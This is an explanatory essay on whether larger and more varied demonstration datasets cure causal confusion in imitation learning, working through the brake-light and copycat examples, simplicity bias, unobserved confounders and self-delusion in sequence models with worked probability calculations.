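# Do larger and more diverse demonstration datasets cure causal confusion in imitation learning?

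## What is causal confusion, and why might more data cure it?

Imitation learning trains a system to act by showing it what an expert did. A person drives a car, or moves a robot arm by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then uses the recording to produce a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. In the simplest form, behavioral cloning, the network predicts from the camera image what the person did with the wheel and pedals, and training adjusts it until the predictions match. Behavioral cloning needs no formal statement of the goal and no dangerous trial and error, and most large robot-control systems now use it.

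Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies on a spurious cue, something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings without being the reason for it. Nothing in the training favours the reason over the cue. A policy that relies on the cue can score well on recorded data and fail once the cue and the reason no longer occur together. The studies that exposed this fault mostly used small datasets, while recent robot systems train on orders of magnitude more data. Park and Levine (2026) point out in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that this leaves it unclear whether such faults go away with more data or are inherent in the method.

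### The brake light

The standard illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identically designed networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. A lamp on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models fit the recordings, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake when the lamp is on. When a pedestrian steps out, nobody has braked yet, so the lamp is off and A does not brake.

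They call the fault "causal misidentification" in the body of the paper, though "causal confusion", from the title, is the name that stuck. They define it as cloned policies failing "by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". Formally, the observation at time *t* consists of several factors. Some unknown subset of them causes the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action influence all the factors, so the nuisance variables become correlated with the current action. For example, the lamp is on now because the driver braked a moment ago, and a driver who braked a moment ago is usually still braking.

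Two probabilities then differ. P(brake | lamp on) is how often the expert brakes in frames where the lamp happens to be on, and it is close to 1. P(brake | do(lamp on)) is how often the expert would brake if someone switched the lamp on from outside. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, and this one would not change how often the expert brakes, since drivers do not look at that lamp to decide whether to stop. Behavioral cloning fits the first probability, but the second matters when the policy takes over the car, because its own actions then decide whether the lamp is on.

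### Why accuracy on held-out recordings does not expose the fault

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test the trained model on held-out data. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it misses model A's error because the same expert made the held-out recordings. In those too, the lamp came on whenever the expert braked, so "brake when the lamp is on" predicts the expert's braking well.

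A test of this kind is an open-loop evaluation. It compares predicted actions with recorded ones, so the policy's errors never affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts on the road or in a simulator, and each action affects the next observation. The two can rank policies in opposite orders. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a study at the self-driving company Waymo, compared a plain clone with an improved model on 10,000 held-out driving examples. The plain clone's predicted paths were closer to the human ones, but the improved model drove far better in closed-loop tests.

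A policy can learn a bad rule and still predict recorded actions well, as a traffic-light example in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows. A car waits at a red light and pulls away on green. A policy that simply repeats the previous action predicts every recorded action correctly except the switch from brake to throttle. But if that policy controls a stationary car, the car never moves. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and consider it the most common form of causal confusion. The driving literature calls the stuck car the inertia problem. The copycat problem occurs only when the expert's actions are similar from moment to moment and the learner can work out the previous action from its inputs, often from just two successive camera frames.

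Held-out loss, which is measured on the expert's states, can also fail to predict how a policy will behave on its own for reasons that have no obvious link to spurious cues. Park and Levine built simulated robot tasks in which a script can generate unlimited new human-like demonstrations. In one experiment, they gave several policies the same information and changed only the numerical scale of some inputs. Training and validation losses were almost indistinguishable, yet success rates differed widely. Success was more closely related to a policy's error on the states it reached by itself, measured against a new plan from the script.

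### The first experiments on the number of demonstrations

To study causal confusion in a controlled setting, de Haan and colleagues added a spurious cue to standard test problems: MountainCar (a weak car that has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" condition, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number at an unmarked position in the input (MountainCar and Hopper) or as a small symbol drawn on the screen (the Atari games). In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game images were unchanged. Both conditions used the same networks and demonstrations.

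Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but their rewards differed when they acted in MountainCar, Hopper and Pong. Averaged over five runs, the reward of policies without the cue climbed towards the expert's level as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never matched it. In Pong, the confounded policy earned less reward even though it had the lower loss on held-out data.

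More of the same data fixed the fault in some cases, though with a drawback, and did not fix it in others within the range tested. The experiment is also artificial, since nobody designs a real robot with its last action printed in the corner of the picture. But cues that arise naturally do the same kind of damage. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) used Pong without any added symbol and found that the ordinary scoreboard was enough to cause causal confusion. Policies trained with the score visible played worse than policies trained with it masked, and the latter still played well when the score was visible again.

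The best early evidence from something like real driving was in a table published for another purpose. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, had trained driving policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some versions also received the car's own recent positions, drawn on an overhead map. De Haan and colleagues reprinted two rows:

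| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance driven between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

(The original label for the first row is "perplexity", but a true perplexity cannot fall below 1. The numbers are cross-entropies.)

History improved prediction but roughly halved the distance the car could drive before the game's own driver had to step in. Results varied widely between runs, with collisions at 6.49 ± 5.72 with history and 3.38 ± 2.55 without, so this table alone would be weak evidence. But Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with the map turned to face north. Adding history lowered loss from 0.969 to 0.853, yet distance also fell, from 235.85 to 96.70. They blamed cloning's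 tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution. The causal interpretation comes from de Haan and colleagues, and the table does not show directly which cue the policies used.

### How to recognise it

A gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores is a reason to look for causal confusion, but it isn't proof, because many other faults produce the same gap. The ChauffeurNet comparison above is an example. Bansal and colleagues had seen that a network may "cheat" by extrapolating from its past motion, for instance by stopping at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. So they hid the past motion in half of the training examples, including when they trained the plain clone. The clone still failed all 20 tests in which the car started off-centre or at a wrong angle, most likely because human drivers had hardly ever shown it how to get back to the middle of the lane. Once the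 training data included artificially displaced paths, the same design recovered in half of the tests.

Better evidence comes from changing the inputs. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) report an unusually clear case on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0, a widely used pretrained robot model, to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. The model received camera images and a reading of the arm's own position. It succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm, but in none at 72 cm or 90 cm.

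They then changed only the position reading, shifting it by the difference in table height. Success returned to 30 of 30 at both heights, so the camera images had been good enough, but the policy had been relying on the position reading. When they removed the reading and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. The robot did better with less information, which de Haan and colleagues call the give-away symptom of causal confusion. The 13 remaining failures at 90 cm seem to have a different cause, the camera's limited view, because wide-angle cameras raised success to 29 of 30.

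The reverse test changes the cause and keeps everything else the same. Bansal and colleagues ran their final model through 20 simulated scenes with the stop sign present and again with it removed, and did the same with other vehicles. The model behaved correctly every time, so for those two behaviours it was responding to the actual cause.

There is also a statistical check for policies with access to history. If a clone is copying its own past actions, its actions should be easier to predict from the previous ones than the expert's are. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, and the clone's actions were easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks. For Hopper, the squared error was 0.0086 on the expert and 0.0011 on the clone. The clone also tended to earn the least reward in the tasks where it was most predictable relative to the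 expert.

These tests help to separate causal confusion from its usual rivals.

- Compounding error. A small mistake takes the policy into a situation the expert never showed, where it makes a larger one. If a policy errs with probability ε per step, the total damage over *T* steps can grow as *T*²ε in the worst case, against *T*ε when it also has training on the states it reaches. A policy that attends to all the right things can still drift like this. The way to tell is to change the suspected cue on the expert's own recorded frames, before any drift has happened. If the predicted action changes, the policy relies on the cue.
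- Lack of capacity. A network that is too small predicts the recordings badly as well. Wang and colleagues had such cases: policies that saw only the overhead map, without the front camera, had losses between 1.38 and 1.52 and never learned to model the expert. A causally confused policy often predicts the recordings better than a sound one does.
- An unrealistic simulator. Simulated traffic may replay a recording and ignore what the policy's car does, and then a collision may be the simulator's fault. Running two policies that differ in a single input through the same simulator mostly deals with this, though a real robot, as in Zhao and colleagues' trials, is more convincing.

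There is also an explanation in terms of how training proceeds, which seems to me-free of conflict with the causal one.

In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that policies with both a camera and the robot's own position readings did 15.8% worse than policies with the camera alone. They let a camera-only policy carry out an assembly task and handed control to the combined policy for ten time steps at a time. The swap did little harm during steady movement but a lot when the robot had to locate the next target. They attribute this to the position readings being compact and reducing the training loss quickly, which leaves little error for the visual part of the network to learn from. That would explain how a policy comes to rely on a spurious cue even when the true cause is visible.

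Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They agree that the symptoms occur but deny that the problem is causal. The learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observes every relevant variable, so nothing confounds the relation between observation and action in the technical sense. They instead attribute the symptoms to a shift in the policy's inputs. The policy's own mistakes contribute to this shift, and too little data or a model that cannot represent the expert makes it worse. If the trouble is finite data and unsuitable models, more data and better models are the natural remedy.

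### Four things people call "more data"

The phrase covers several different changes to a training set-up, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

More hours means a longer recording of the same kind of behaviour. Bansal and colleagues had about 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, but with pure imitation the car still got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. Park and Levine found two tasks in which training on a larger dataset from the same source gave slightly worse results than training on a smaller one, and making the network four times larger did not remove the effect.

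More variety means the demonstrations differ in ways that affect the cue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred mostly against one background colour, and the policy learned to use the colour. Changing the make-up of the dataset by rebalancing the demonstrations that caused the problem raised the success rate to 84%.

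Variety is harder to supply when the cue lies in the past. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *BPP* that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover only a tiny share of them. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code and keep count of the buttons it had pressed. Extra training on that count made the network more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but success at the task fell from 56% to 19%.

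Bigger or pretrained models add other kinds of data, such as images and text from the internet or recordings of other robots. The hope is that a network that already recognises pens and pedestrians will rely less on shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues' pen experiment shows that pretraining does not guarantee this, at least when the final demonstrations all come from one table height.

A policy can be trained on data from its own actions, where its mistakes can break the correlation that misled it. In a grocery-packing task in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), a policy first trained on exploratory data packed an item the instruction had not named in 3 of 20 trials. After further training on the robot's own attempts, it did so in none. De Haan and colleagues' proposed remedy, which tests candidate causes by acting or by asking the expert, also falls into this category.

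### The optimistic case

The argument for more data is that a spurious cue helps a learner only as long as it agrees with the cause. Suppose the two disagree in a share δ of the recorded frames. A policy that follows the cue gets about δ of the frames wrong, while a policy that follows the cause gets them right, so training favours the second policy by that margin. If the demonstrations are varied enough, every spurious cue fails somewhere, and the only rule that fits all the data is the one the expert used. The term "overlap" refers to the cases where the cue and the cause disagree.

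Spencer and colleagues state that behavioral cloning recovers the expert's behaviour if the learner observes all the variables and has infinite data covering every situation. The confounded policies that caught up when given enough demonstrations are also consistent with this.

The share δ also shows why more hours and more variety can have such different effects. In a thirty-second wait at a red light, recorded at ten frames per second, repeating the last action is wrong in one frame out of 300. A thousand such waits contain a thousand informative frames, which are harder for a network to memorise one by one, but δ is still 1/300 and the copying rule is still more than 99% accurate. Raising δ requires different driving, such as traffic in which cars constantly stop and start.

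The kind of variety that helps depends on the cue. Recording in more rooms will break a link between a background colour and a pulling motion. The link between a brake pedal and its lamp will not weaken with recordings from more cities, in rain or at night, because pressing the pedal lights the lamp in all of them. The lamp and the driver's action fail to match only at the instants when the driver starts or stops braking, which are a small part of any drive.

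## Would unlimited demonstrations be enough in principle?

Unlimited demonstrations are enough if the recordings contain overlap (frames in which the cause and the spurious cue disagree) and the learner can perceive the cause. Without overlap, a rule based on the cue and a rule based on the cause predict the same action in every frame, so more frames of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes a robot-manipulation competition entry in which a student policy learned to toggle a switch by imitating a teacher policy. In the states the teacher visited, moving 4 cm and pushing as far as the switch fit the demonstrations equally well, and the student learned to move 4 cm. A million more demonstrations from those states would still have fit both behaviors. The finished system earned a perfect score on the task, but its training data also included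 episodes in which the teacher took over control.

Statistical tests on the recordings cannot always distinguish a cause from a spurious cue either. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard test from causal discovery, the field that infers causes from data. The test checks whether a factor still carries information about the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known. In MountainCar, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the spurious cue carried 0.654. Given the previous observation and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would find hardly any causes, and the spurious cue scored slightly higher than either real one. The car's position and speed add no information because they follow exactly from the previous step.

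### A pedestrian, a lamp and an imperfect camera

Many real problems fall between these extremes. The cause and the cue sometimes disagree, but the learner sees the cause imperfectly. A small version of the brake-light example shows the result.

- A pedestrian is either present or absent, and this changes from one frame to the next with probability 0.02.
- The expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is present.
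- The dashboard lamp shows whether the car was braking in the previous frame.
- The learner's camera gives the wrong answer in 5% of frames, at random.

In the demonstrations, copying the lamp predicts the expert's action correctly in 98% of frames. Following the camera does so in 95%.

The critical frames are those in which a pedestrian has just appeared, the lamp is off, and the camera reports a pedestrian. The lamp is off because nobody was there a moment ago, so before we consider the camera's report, the odds that somebody is there now are 0.02 to 0.98. The report multiplies these odds by 19, because the camera reports a pedestrian in 95% of frames that contain one and 5% of frames that don't.

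Odds of braking = (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 19 / 49 ≈ 0.39

Probability of braking = 19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 0.28

So when the lamp is off and the camera reports a pedestrian, the report is a false alarm 72% of the time and the expert drives on. The expert brakes in the other 28% of cases, but a policy that takes the more likely action always drives on. If the camera reports nobody, the probability of braking is only about 0.001. A car that starts with the brake off therefore keeps its lamp off, the same probabilities apply in the next frame, and it never brakes. By symmetry, a car that starts with the brake on never releases it, which is the inertia problem. More training frames make the 28% estimate more precise but don't change which action is more likely.

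This policy is right in 98% of recorded frames, but on the road it is right only when no pedestrian is there, which in this example is half the time. A policy that followed the camera and ignored the lamp would be right in 95% of frames, both in the recordings and on the road.

A longer memory would not fix this. In the demonstrations, the lamp shows exactly whether a pedestrian was there in the previous frame, so earlier camera frames add nothing and the best predictor ignores them. On the road, the lamp shows the policy's own last action, and its estimated probability of a pedestrian is still 0.28 after the camera has reported one ten times in a row. Without the lamp, two reports in a row would already make a pedestrian 99.6% likely.

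A policy that samples its action from the learned probabilities does better. It starts braking after about four frames on average and gets about 90% of frames right on the road, which is still worse than having no lamp.

### What does change the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the probability of braking when the lamp is off and the camera reports a pedestrian.

| | Odds before the camera's report | Factor from the camera | Probability of braking | What the policy learns |
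|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02 to 0.98 | 19 | 0.28 | Copy the lamp |
| Camera errs in 1% of frames | 0.02 to 0.98 | 99 | 0.67 | Follow the camera |
| State flips in 10% of frames | 0.10 to 0.90 | 19 | 0.68 | Follow the camera |
| A coin toss sets the lamp | 0.50 to 0.50 | 19 | 0.95 | Follow the camera |

Better perception, a different mix of data, or an intervention on the lamp would each fix the problem, but more data of the same kind would not. The calculation also shows that the policy follows the camera if the state changes more often than the camera errs, and copies the lamp if the state changes less often. Here the state changes 2% of the time and the camera errs 5% of the time, so the policy copies the lamp.

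Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, make the same comparison for policies in general. Copying past actions has the lower training loss when the share of frames in which the expert's action changes unexpectedly is smaller than the error of the best-performing policy. They assume plentiful data, so overfitting isn't the cause. They also admit that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other policy might have both higher reward and lower error than the copying policy.

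Their remedy gives more weight to the frames in which the action changes, without adding new recordings. A small network learns to predict the expert's action from past actions alone, and the frames it gets wrong then count for more when the policy trains. In the pedestrian example, counting each of these frames three times raises the probability from 0.28 to 0.54, enough to make the car brake.

Removing the lamp from the input would also work, but real observations often contain a substitute for it. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast autonomous flight, a policy copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy used the measured velocity in the same way.

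The problem does not depend on the particular numbers or on a lamp. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) study policies that see part of the relevant state only through noisy measurements. If conditions change between training and use, cloning can have a bias that more demonstrations do not remove. Leaving out the measurements does not reliably help. The changes they consider come from outside the policy, such as a hospital with differently calibrated instruments, whereas in the pedestrian example the policy's own actions change what the lamp indicates.

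### Spencer and colleagues' three regimes

Spencer and colleagues offer a more general answer that depends on two assumptions. Realizability means that the learner can represent a policy that matches the expert exactly. Coverage means that the expert visits, at least occasionally, every state that the learned policy will reach. They measure coverage by a number C, the largest factor by which any state is more common under the learned policy than under the expert. They analyse three regimes, each with infinite data.

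- In the easy regime, the expert is realizable. Cloning can reduce the error to zero, and their advice is to collect as much data as possible and use a sufficiently flexible model.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the expert is not realizable but C is finite. If cloning has an error rate ε on the demonstrations, its extra cost over *T* steps is at most *TCuε* or *T²ε*, whichever is smaller. Here *u* is a limit on how much a single wrong action can cost. With a simulator, they can bring the cost down to the order of *Tε* without asking the expert again.
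- In the hard regime, the expert is not realizable and never visits some of the states that the learner reaches. C is then infinite, and only repeated access to the expert rules out a cost of the order of *T²ε*.

In the easy regime, a policy with exactly zero error on the expert's states never leaves those states, so relying on a spurious cue does no harm as long as the world stays the same. But real policies make small errors, and the world changes. For example, the robot that put pens into a holder at one table height had no trouble until the height changed.

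The pedestrian example belongs to the Goldilocks regime. The learner cannot match the expert exactly because its camera makes errors, and Spencer and colleagues count partial observability among the obstacles to realizability. Frames with a pedestrian present and the lamp off make up 1% of the demonstrations but 50% of the frames that the policy that never brakes encounters, so C is 50. With ε at 0.02 and *u* at 1, the bound allows an error in every frame, and the policy actually errs in half of them. Its 2% error on the demonstrations seemed small only because the expert rarely visits the states where the policy fails.

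One of their remedies, weighting the recorded states by how often the learner visits them, would not help this car if the weights depended only on the lamp and the camera. Every frame with the lamp off and a pedestrian reported would get the same weight, so the expert would still brake in only 28% of them. Wen and colleagues' weights help because they also depend on what the expert did.

Spencer and colleagues object to de Haan and colleagues' causal account partly over definitions. In the technical sense, an observation and an action are confounded only if P(action | do(observation)) differs from P(action | observation), and they found no such difference in the test problems. They also say that stronger optimisation and different models gave reasonable results on these problems.

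Their experiments partly support this. With 25 expert demonstrations in MountainCar, cloning scored −105.4 with the previous action as an input and −107.8 without it, while the expert scored −99.6. So the extra input did no harm in this task, where de Haan and colleagues had found it harmful. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, adding the previous action lowered the score from 5,349 to 4,451, although results varied widely between runs. They do not report this comparison for Hopper, where de Haan and colleagues also found the input harmful.

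Both sides agree that an unobserved common cause can make cloning fail even with infinite data. The pedestrian is one such cause, because their presence determines both the lamp and the expert's next action, and the learner sees them only through a faulty camera. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the original brake-light example in the same way, with the road hazard as the hidden variable. Spencer and colleagues' objection therefore holds for fully observed test problems, but it gives little reason for confidence about cars with imperfect cameras, and even less when experts act on something the learner cannot see at all.

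### Why training may prefer the simpler cue

The calculations above assume a learner that finds the best predictor for its data. Actual networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error and tends to favour simple rules over complex ones. This tendency, known as simplicity bias, matters here because a lamp is much easier to detect than a pedestrian.

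Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong this preference is. They joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that each image in one class showed a zero and a car, and each image in the other showed a one and a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but networks trained on 50,000 such images used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs did not affect their performance, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. In artificial datasets, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature even when the complex ones predicted the class more accurately.

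*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen in a linear model. One input always gave the right answer. A second input, ten times larger in scale, agreed with it 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs were noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but scored below 40% on test data in which the large input agreed with the first only 10% of the time. It had used the large input for most of the training examples and the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions.

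They prove that this outcome is very likely when the cue is strong enough and the exceptions are few relative to the number of inputs. With a fixed number of inputs, more data of the same kind eventually adds enough exceptions that the theorem no longer applies, and the extra data may then help. But camera images have so many inputs that reaching this point could take a very large dataset. A different training objective can help without new data. When the objective requires equal confidence on every example, the linear model relies only on the input that is always right.

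Another analysis of a linear model produces a condition in which the number of examples does not appear. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), gradient descent favours the spurious cue if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s is the strength of the cue in the input, β_c is the strength of the cause, and α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the right answer. If α is 0.98, the cue needs to be only about 4% stronger than the cause. If α is 0.5, the left side is zero and the cue has no advantage at all. Doubling the dataset leaves α where it was.

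Volume does matter in Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of a dataset. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits per example to correct its predictions. A complex rule based on the cause beats a simple rule based on the cue once the number of examples N is large enough:

N > (L_cause − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_cause)

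Suppose the pedestrian example had a perfect camera, and a rule for recognising pedestrians took a million bits more to describe than "copy the lamp". When the state flips in 2% of frames, copying the lamp requires 0.14 bits per frame to correct its errors, so the better rule gives a shorter total description after about 7 million frames, or 196 hours at ten frames per second. If the state flips in 10% of frames, the corrections take 0.47 bits per frame and 59 hours are enough. The right kind of variety therefore greatly reduces the recording time needed. The original camera errs in 5% of frames, so at the 2% flip rate it predicts the expert less well on its own than the lamp does, however many frames are recorded.

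Marty and colleagues also found a limit to how much additional data helps. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits that carried a misleading colour and a small watermark. Each environment had its own set of watermarks, and a network could use them only by memorising many patterns. Networks relied most on the digit's shape with intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they learned the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but would be useless in a new environment. Across the experiments, the dataset sizes at which the formula predicted networks would switch features had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual sizes. The images were simple and their features were easy to separate, so the formula is more useful for explaining the pattern than for deciding how many demonstrations to record.

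The choice of optimizer, the procedure that updates the network's parameters, also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer, relied less on a coloured patch than networks trained with plain gradient descent. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that plain gradient descent can do better than either Adam or the newer Muon when the spurious cue is faint, because it favours the dominant feature, which is then the digit. It did worse than Muon when the cue was strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies no existing general solution to simplicity bias and proposes one that trains a network repeatedly, blocking the features it has already learned.

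### What labelled environments add

Pooling recordings from several places can hide how a correlation differs from place to place. Labeling each recording with its source makes the difference visible. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) uses such labels to separate causes from spurious cues without further access to the expert.

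One of their tests uses intensive care records, and the policy has to predict whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator. They added a spurious variable that matched the doctors' action with probability 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. In the pooled data it matches about 15% of the time, so a learner can be right about 85% of the time by predicting the opposite of the variable. The environment labels show that this relation is unstable. In the test environment the variable matched 80% of the time, so predicting the opposite would be wrong 80% of the time.

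The method splits each observation into a part that all environments share and a part specific to each one. A classifier is trained to predict the environment from the shared part, and training changes the shared part until the classifier can't. Other training objectives keep the two parts independent and ensure that together they can predict the next observation. The policy receives only the shared part and is also penalized for entering states unlike those the expert visited.

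In the ventilator test, the method matched 85.5% of the doctors' actions, compared with 78.3% for behavioral cloning. Environment labels alone were not enough to produce this gain. Bica and colleagues also added a penalty from invariant risk minimization, an earlier technique that uses the labels to look for a predictor that works best in every environment at once. The penalty raised cloning only to 79.1% and lowered the accuracy of the three other imitation methods they tested, in some cases only slightly.

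The method needs at least two environments and makes strong assumptions. The environments must differ through interventions on the spurious variables, not on the causes. The causes must behave the same way in every environment, and the current observation must contain everything that influenced the expert. Bica and colleagues give no bound on the error in a new environment.

For the brake light, labelled recordings from two cities would meet the first requirement if the lamps in one city were disconnected. Differences in traffic might also let a learner see that the lamp is a less stable guide to braking than the camera. If pedestrians come and go in 2% of frames in one city and 10% in the other, the expert brakes in 98% of frames with the lamp on in the first city and 90% in the second. When the camera reports a pedestrian, the expert brakes in 95% of frames in both cities. But this example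 breaks two of the method's assumptions, because the pedestrians behave differently in the two cities and the camera misses some of them.

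## What if the demonstrator acted on something the learner cannot see?

A learner that cannot see the reason for an action can only fit the expert's average behaviour across situations that look alike. More demonstrations make the estimate of that average more precise, but they don't change the average.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice even when they can't see it. A self-driving car that learns from them sees the same road but has no forecast. Suppose there is ice on half of all days, and the drivers go at 40 km/h on those days and 80 km/h on the others. From the camera image alone, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 60 km/h every day. That is too fast for ice and needlessly slow otherwise, and a million more hours of data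 from the same drivers would not change it. A better camera, which was enough in the pedestrian example, would not help here.

If the car also knows its own recent speed, cloning produces the copycat problem. A recorded driver who is doing 80 has heard that there is no ice, so the driver's speed indicates what the forecast was. The car's own speed doesn't, because the car chose it without knowing the forecast. An otherwise harmless input can therefore become a spurious cue when the learner cannot see what the demonstrator acted on.

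### Which experts can a learner imitate?

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, answer this with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it affects. They assume that the learner already knows the exact distribution of everything it can observe, so the amount of data plays no role. The learner has to match the expert's results, measured by a reward it never sees, but it doesn't have to copy every action.

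Their example uses drone videos of motorway traffic. The videos show the speeds and positions of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watched. Two diagrams differ in a single arrow:

- Not imitable: the tail light affects the driver's action, and it also affects how good that action is.
- Imitable: the tail light affects the driver's action but has no other influence on the result.

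The criterion is applied to the diagram with all arrows out of the action removed. It requires a set of variables that the learner observes and that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward. If such a set exists, cloning the expert from exactly those variables gives the expert's results. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee those results, but the probabilities in the recordings can sometimes still identify a policy that matches the expert, for instance when the learner observes a variable that carries the action's entire effect on the reward. In the first diagram, the path from the action back to the tail light and on to the reward stays open, because the learner would have to observe the light to block it. The second diagram has no such path, so the clone can average over the light's state without performing worse.

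The loss in the first case can be large. Zhang and colleagues describe a version with yes-or-no variables in which the expert always earns a reward of 1. The right action depends on whether the light and the visible traffic variable agree, and the light is on or off at random. In the recordings, the expert accelerates half the time whatever the traffic variable is. The clone does the same, so it matches the observed behaviour perfectly but earns only 0.5 on average.

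If the learner observes everything the expert acted on, the criterion holds and behavioral cloning is valid. But adding only some of the missing inputs can make imitation worse. In another test, the learner could also see whether a car in the left lane was braking. That car's driver reacted to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which also affected the reward. Cloning from the front car's speed alone produced a reward distribution 0.0018 away from the expert's, where zero is a perfect match, while cloning from both inputs produced one 0.2937 away. The light and the weather both influence the braking, and observing a common effect can make its causes statistically dependent.

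*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to a series of actions by checking the last action first and working backwards. Both versions need a correct causal diagram, which nobody has for raw camera images, so they are more useful for showing that the limit exists than for deciding what a particular car can learn.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

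*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why a sequence model with a long memory fails to work out the hidden cause as it goes along. A sequence model is a network that predicts the next item in a record of actions and observations from all the items before it.

In the simplest case, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. In every recording the opened box held the prize, so after its own random choice the model predicts a prize with probability 1, an error called self-delusion. The correct probability is still one half.

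The second case is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained to imitate this expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its next estimate depends on whether it counts its own pull as evidence that arm 3 is the best.

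| | Weight for arm 3 | Weight for each other arm | Probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pull counts as evidence | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.33 |
| Own pull does not count | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

A pull by the expert would favour arm 3 as the best arm by six to one over any other, while a loss counts against it by only three to one. So if the model treats its own pull like the expert's, it becomes more confident in the arm it has just pulled, whether it wins or loses. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sample runs, the model tried arm 3, then arm 4, and then pulled arm 3 eighteen times in a row. The best arm was arm 1, and the model won five of the twenty rounds.

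More data does not correct this, because the calculation in the first row of the table is right for the recordings, where the expert made the pulls. Vuorio and colleagues trained a network with memory on the same problem, using new expert data for every update so that the network could not overfit. It closely matched the deluded calculation and did much worse than the expert.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden cause, *a* the action and *o* the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are:

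Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen this action, and learns only from the action's effects. A trained network has no such term to delete, so Ortega and colleagues change the training instead. The learner chooses an action, which is added to its history. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability that the learner assigns to the expert's action.

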